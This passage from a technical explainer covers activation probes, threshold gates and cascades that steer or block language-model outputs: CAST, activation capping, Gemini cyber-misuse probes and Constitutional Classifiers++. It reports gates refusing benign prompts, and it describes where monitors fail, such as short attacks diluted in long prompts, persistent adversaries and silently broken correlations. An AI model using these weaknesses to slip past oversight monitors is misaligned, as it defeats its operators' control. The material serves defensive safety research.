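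The size of the added vector also matters. In the two-coordinate example, adding the mean difference once moves an average "absent" activation to the average "present" one, where activations from real inputs are common. Adding it five times moves the activation to (9, 0), far from anything an input would produce, and a change in behaviour there may come from normally inactive pathways. An effect is more informative if it appears while the projection onto v stays within its usual range, and if random vectors of the same length don't produce it. Even then, we need swap or erasure tests to show that the model relies on the direction, along with evidence about which components write to it and read from it.

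## Gating a model's behaviour with a threshold

A gate limits the side effects of steering by steering the model only on inputs that seem to need it. It computes a score from the activations and acts when the score passes a threshold. The action might be to steer the model, refuse the request, cut off the reply, or send the conversation to a slower and more accurate check. If the score comes from a linear probe, raising the threshold shifts the hyperplane without changing its orientation.

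### Conditional activation steering

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a gate called CAST that makes a model refuse some kinds of request and respond to the rest as usual.

1. Collect contrasting prompts. They generated 4,050 harmful requests in 45 categories and paired each with a random instruction from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday tasks.
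2. Average the activations over the tokens of each prompt, centre them, and take the first principal component. This is the condition vector c.
3. Score a new activation h by the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c.
4. Search for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison (above or below) that best separate the training prompts. "Best" means the highest F1 score, which balances the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of flags that are right.
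5. If the score meets the condition, add a behaviour vector for refusal at every later step of the reply. This vector comes from the same instructions followed by typical openings of a refusal or of a helpful answer.

The score in step 3 equals |c·h| / (‖c‖‖h‖), so h and −h get the same value and the boundary is not quite a hyperplane. The method also applies a tanh function to the projection first, which keeps this symmetry. In Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opened when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048, meaning h was within about three degrees of perpendicular to c. If all prompts project onto the same side of c, the absolute value has no effect and the rule acts much like a linear boundary.

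The test used 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which had ordinary safety training, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. The models are old, but the result showed that a gate can make steering selective. Reversing the threshold comparison makes a model refuse everything except a chosen topic, such as health questions. This worked better for topics that differ clearly from the others, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions.

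The weakness of this test is its harmless prompts, which came from the same dataset as the harmless training prompts. Few everyday instructions resemble a harmful request, so a gate could pass the test and still make the model refuse a student who asks how a nerve agent affects the body.

### Damage near the boundary

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *PatchBench*. For each of eight models, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. They then generated 19 harmful variants of each request, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 benign neighbours. Five neighbours kept the request's structure but had a harmless purpose, and five reused its harmful words in a harmless question. The table compares no steering, CAST, and the same kind of refusal steering applied to every prompt.

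| Model | Harmful prompts refused (none / CAST / always on) | Benign neighbours answered (none / CAST / always on) | Change in MMLU, points (CAST / always on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% / 82% / 88% | 97% / 71% / 48% | −0.07 / −6.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% / 59% / 87% | 99% / 77% / 28% | −0.5 / −17.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32% / 68% / 90% | 99% / 91% / 63% | −1.2 / −21.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40% / 83% / 96% | 99% / 82% / 67% | −3.4 / −20.8 |

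The gate clearly helps, since steering every prompt does far more damage to benign neighbours and exam questions. But on Llama, CAST barely changed the MMLU score while the model stopped answering about a quarter of the benign neighbours. This is probably because exam questions seldom come near the boundary, so they rarely trigger steering and the score doesn't reflect the gate's mistakes. With CAST, Llama mostly refused benign prompts that shared a harmful prompt's structure, while Gemma mostly refused those that shared its words.

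### Gates on parts of the vector, and gates on the training data

CAST adds the whole steering vector or none of it. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) instead gates each coordinate of the activation separately, in two steps. The first step is fixed in advance and keeps only coordinates that reliably separate the desired and undesired examples. With 700 examples of each kind, that means an AUROC below roughly 0.39 or above roughly 0.61. The second step uses two bell curves for each coordinate, one fitted to its values in the desired examples and one to its values in the undesired examples. At every token, it steers the coordinate only if its current value is more likely under the undesired curve.

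On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, Gemma-3 4B produced toxic continuations 6.52% of the time. DSAS, which scales the steering by a probe's output, reduced this to 3.52%, and adding the per-coordinate gates reduced it to 0.48%. With CAST as the outer gate, adding them reduced the rate from 3.70% to 2.14%. Each figure with steering is the lowest rate the method reached over a range of steering strengths without raising perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering its MMLU score by more than 3%. Because the best strength was picked using the reported results, every method looks somewhat better than it should, but the gap is large. It is less clear why the gates work so well, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary.

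A gate can also check whether the examples behind the steering vector are any guide to the present input. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, score how much support a prompt has among the training activations, using a sum that gives nearby examples more weight. They compare this with the support for a reference set of ordinary prompts. If r is the share of reference prompts with better support than the new one, the steering strength is multiplied by

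g = min{1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)}.

With p = 0.9, steering runs at full strength up to r = 0.9, at half strength at r = 0.95, and not at all when the prompt has less support than every reference prompt.

They also tried a simpler gate based on the distance to the nearest undesired examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, they added it to four steering methods fitted on TruthfulQA. Scores on school mathematics and MMLU stayed close to those of the unsteered model, but the gate lowered scores on TruthfulQA itself by 1.8 to 4.5 points. This trade-off is good for a trait like truthfulness but would be worse for safety steering, because an unusual attack may also lie far from the training data, and the gate would then switch the protection off.

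The same idea works outside language models. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the image generator Flux.1 away from unwanted content. The steering strength depends on how closely the prompt's embedding matches the concept's, and on a linear classifier applied to the generator's activations. If the classifier gives the concept probability p, the method multiplies the strength by about p/(1 − p), up to a maximum. This factor is about 0.1 at p = 0.1, 1 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9. On 4,703 prompts meant to elicit inappropriate images, steering reduced a nudity detector's count from 612 to 105. The gate on prompt similarity probably contributed little to this reduction, since Konovalova and colleagues found it optional when removing a single concept. It matters more when several steering vectors are loaded at once and each should act only on the prompts relevant to it.

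### Limits on a projection

The score and the action can share one direction. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction along which a chat model's usual assistant persona differs from the other characters it can play. They then set a floor on the projection onto that direction. For a unit vector v and floor τ, the rule is

h′ = h − v × min(v·h − τ, 0).

If the projection is already at least τ, the rule leaves the activation unchanged. If the projection is 0.5 and τ is 2, the rule adds 1.5v. An activation whose projection is below τ moves to the nearest point on the hyperplane v·h = τ.

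They called the method activation capping and applied it to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a harmful character, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on four benchmarks. They chose the layers and the floor using these same evaluations, so the reduction is probably somewhat overstated. The best floor was the 25th percentile of projections in their calibration data, which was close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. Capping at that level presumably slightly alters many harmless replies too, though not enough to lower the benchmark score.

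The floor also depends on the data used to calibrate it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors set on English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal activations in another language project below the English floor, capping changes its replies in that language even when nothing is wrong.

### Setting the threshold from costs and base rates

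When harmful requests are rare, most of a gate's flags can be wrong even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a gate catches 90% of these and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99.9% of the same gate's flags would be right. For half the flags to be right in real traffic, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%.

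In general, if a share π of requests is harmful and the gate catches a share c of them and flags a share f of the rest, the share of correct flags is

πc / [πc + (1 − π)f].

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what the action costs. If a missed harmful request costs M and a false alarm costs F, the average cost per request is

πM(1 − c) + (1 − π)Ff.

The threshold that minimises this loss flags a request when its score is at least (F/M) × (1 − π)/π times as likely for a harmful request as for a harmless one.

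Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each class, with means of 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful (π = 1/10,000), the threshold is 2.27, where a score is about 10 times as likely for a harmful request as for a harmless one. The figures below are per million requests.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right | Total cost, in false alarms |
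|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 91 | 50,000 | 0.2% | 58,800 |
| 2.27 | 77 | 11,700 | 0.7% | 34,900 |
| 3.09 | 46 | 1,000 | 4.4% | 54,600 |

At the best threshold, more than 99% of flags are wrong. This may be fine if a flag only triggers a second check. If each flag caused a refusal, that error rate would be unacceptable, but F would also be higher, which would raise the best threshold. Designers therefore have to choose a gate's action and threshold together.

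### Finding a short signal in a long prompt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Google DeepMind approached these choices for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and set each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the ratio of 50 to 5 would be suitable if a miss were about 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary false alarm, as in the illustration above.

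The hardest shift was from short prompts to long ones. A probe that averages its token scores misses a short attack in a long text. Suppose 200 tokens of an attack score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is +0.2, which a threshold at zero catches. In a prompt of a million tokens it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless text. Taking the highest score instead gives +5 in both cases but, as mentioned earlier, causes more false alarms on long harmless texts.

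Kramár and colleagues tested both effects on attacks placed in or around whole code repositories. Every probe in the table was trained only on short prompts.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Probe with 20 heads, highest token for each | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
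| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

They selected the window probe for further work. It computes a learned weighted average over each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average as its score. This reduces the effect of a single stray token, but a short attack still produces a high score. The probe first passes activations through a small neural network, so its boundary is not a hyperplane. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave a similar error of 2.4%, but took 22 times as much compute.

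The paper reports an error of 2.5% for one of the probes and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although its text says that probe outperformed every language model. The argument for probes is their cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower because the model has already computed the activations.

### Cascades

A cascade uses a cheap score to decide when to run an expensive check. The version for Gemini has two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one are flagged, and a language model classifies only those in between. A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. When Flash classified 8% of prompts, the error was lower than either could reach alone. This can happen when the probe's extreme scores are right on prompts that Flash gets wrong. However, the error bars are wide, and the researchers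 chose the best operating points using the test data. Google had already used these findings in deploying misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

Anthropic's system scores the model's reply as well as the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to activations from all layers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe must score every token, but its training labels apply to whole conversations. A harmful conversation may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for a low score on that opening. The researchers therefore weighted each token's loss by the exponential of the token's score, so that tokens with low scores contribute little to the loss. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

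They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training. One token scoring +20 among fifteen scoring −2 gives an average of about −0.6, so a single spike does not trigger an alarm. In use, a running average has the same effect and uses less memory.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the two helped more than combining two text classifiers, whose outputs were more alike. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system refused 0.05%. The system needed about one-fortieth of the computation of running one language-model classifier on everything. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

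A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million requests. If 100 of those million requests were harmful, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct. The cascade makes false alarms rarer and less serious, but it doesn't remove this base-rate problem. All such systems also remain vulnerable to determined adversaries, who can keep changing their prompts until one gets through.

### Numerical drift and delays

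A deployed gate receives slightly different values from the ones its developers fitted it on, because chips round intermediate results, and the rounding depends on the number format and on how many requests the server processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this effect in September 2026, using probes for sentiment and spam on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

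| Probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Where the generated tokens matched | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding has little direct effect on the probe, but it sometimes changes the model's next token, and from then on the probe is applied to a different text. Most of the resulting changes in verdict don't show up in accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 points at the 20th token because about as many verdicts changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the number of requests per batch flipped none of 201,960 verdicts.

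Rounding therefore seems a minor concern for gates that read the prompt, but Khatri did not measure how many individual decisions would change at a strict threshold. If 0.076% of verdicts changed, that would be 760 in a million requests, nearly as many as all the false alarms in the base-rate example. The real number could be much lower, since few requests score close to a strict threshold, though Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding.

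*Undercurrent*, an open-source library by Khatri (2026), can run a probe in the path of generation, where it can stop a reply, or alongside generation, where it only observes. The operator must also choose in advance whether a reply continues unchecked or stops if a probe in the path takes too long. vLLM, a widely used serving engine, typically generates at least one more token after the probe signals a stop, and waiting for one request's probe delays every other request in the batch.

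### Gating without knowing the mechanism

A gate that blocks or escalates requests only needs a score that predicts harm. If a probe for cyberattack requests responds to the jargon attackers use, it is not evidence of how the model represents attacks. But it may still catch 90% of attack requests, and its operator can check this on labelled examples without examining the model's internals.

A direction's causal effect on behaviour matters more when the threshold triggers steering. CAST uses a condition vector to detect harmful requests and a separate behaviour vector to change the output, so the accuracy of the first is no evidence that the second works. Capping uses one direction for both purposes. If that direction correlated with harmful behaviour without affecting it, the floor would take effect at the right moments but would not change the behaviour.

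Even for blocking, not knowing what the score responds to is risky if the correlation can break unnoticed. A new model version, language or style of request could break it, and the resulting misses are hard to see because people complain about false alarms but don't report harmful requests that got through. In the base-rate example, the gate misses 10 harmful requests per million, so an audit of 10,000 random unflagged requests would find 0.1 of them on average. If the gate stopped catching anything, the same audit would find one on average, and more than a third of such audits would find none. An operator who knew which features of a request drive the score could test for this failure directly, by rewriting known attacks without those features and checking whether the gate still flags them.
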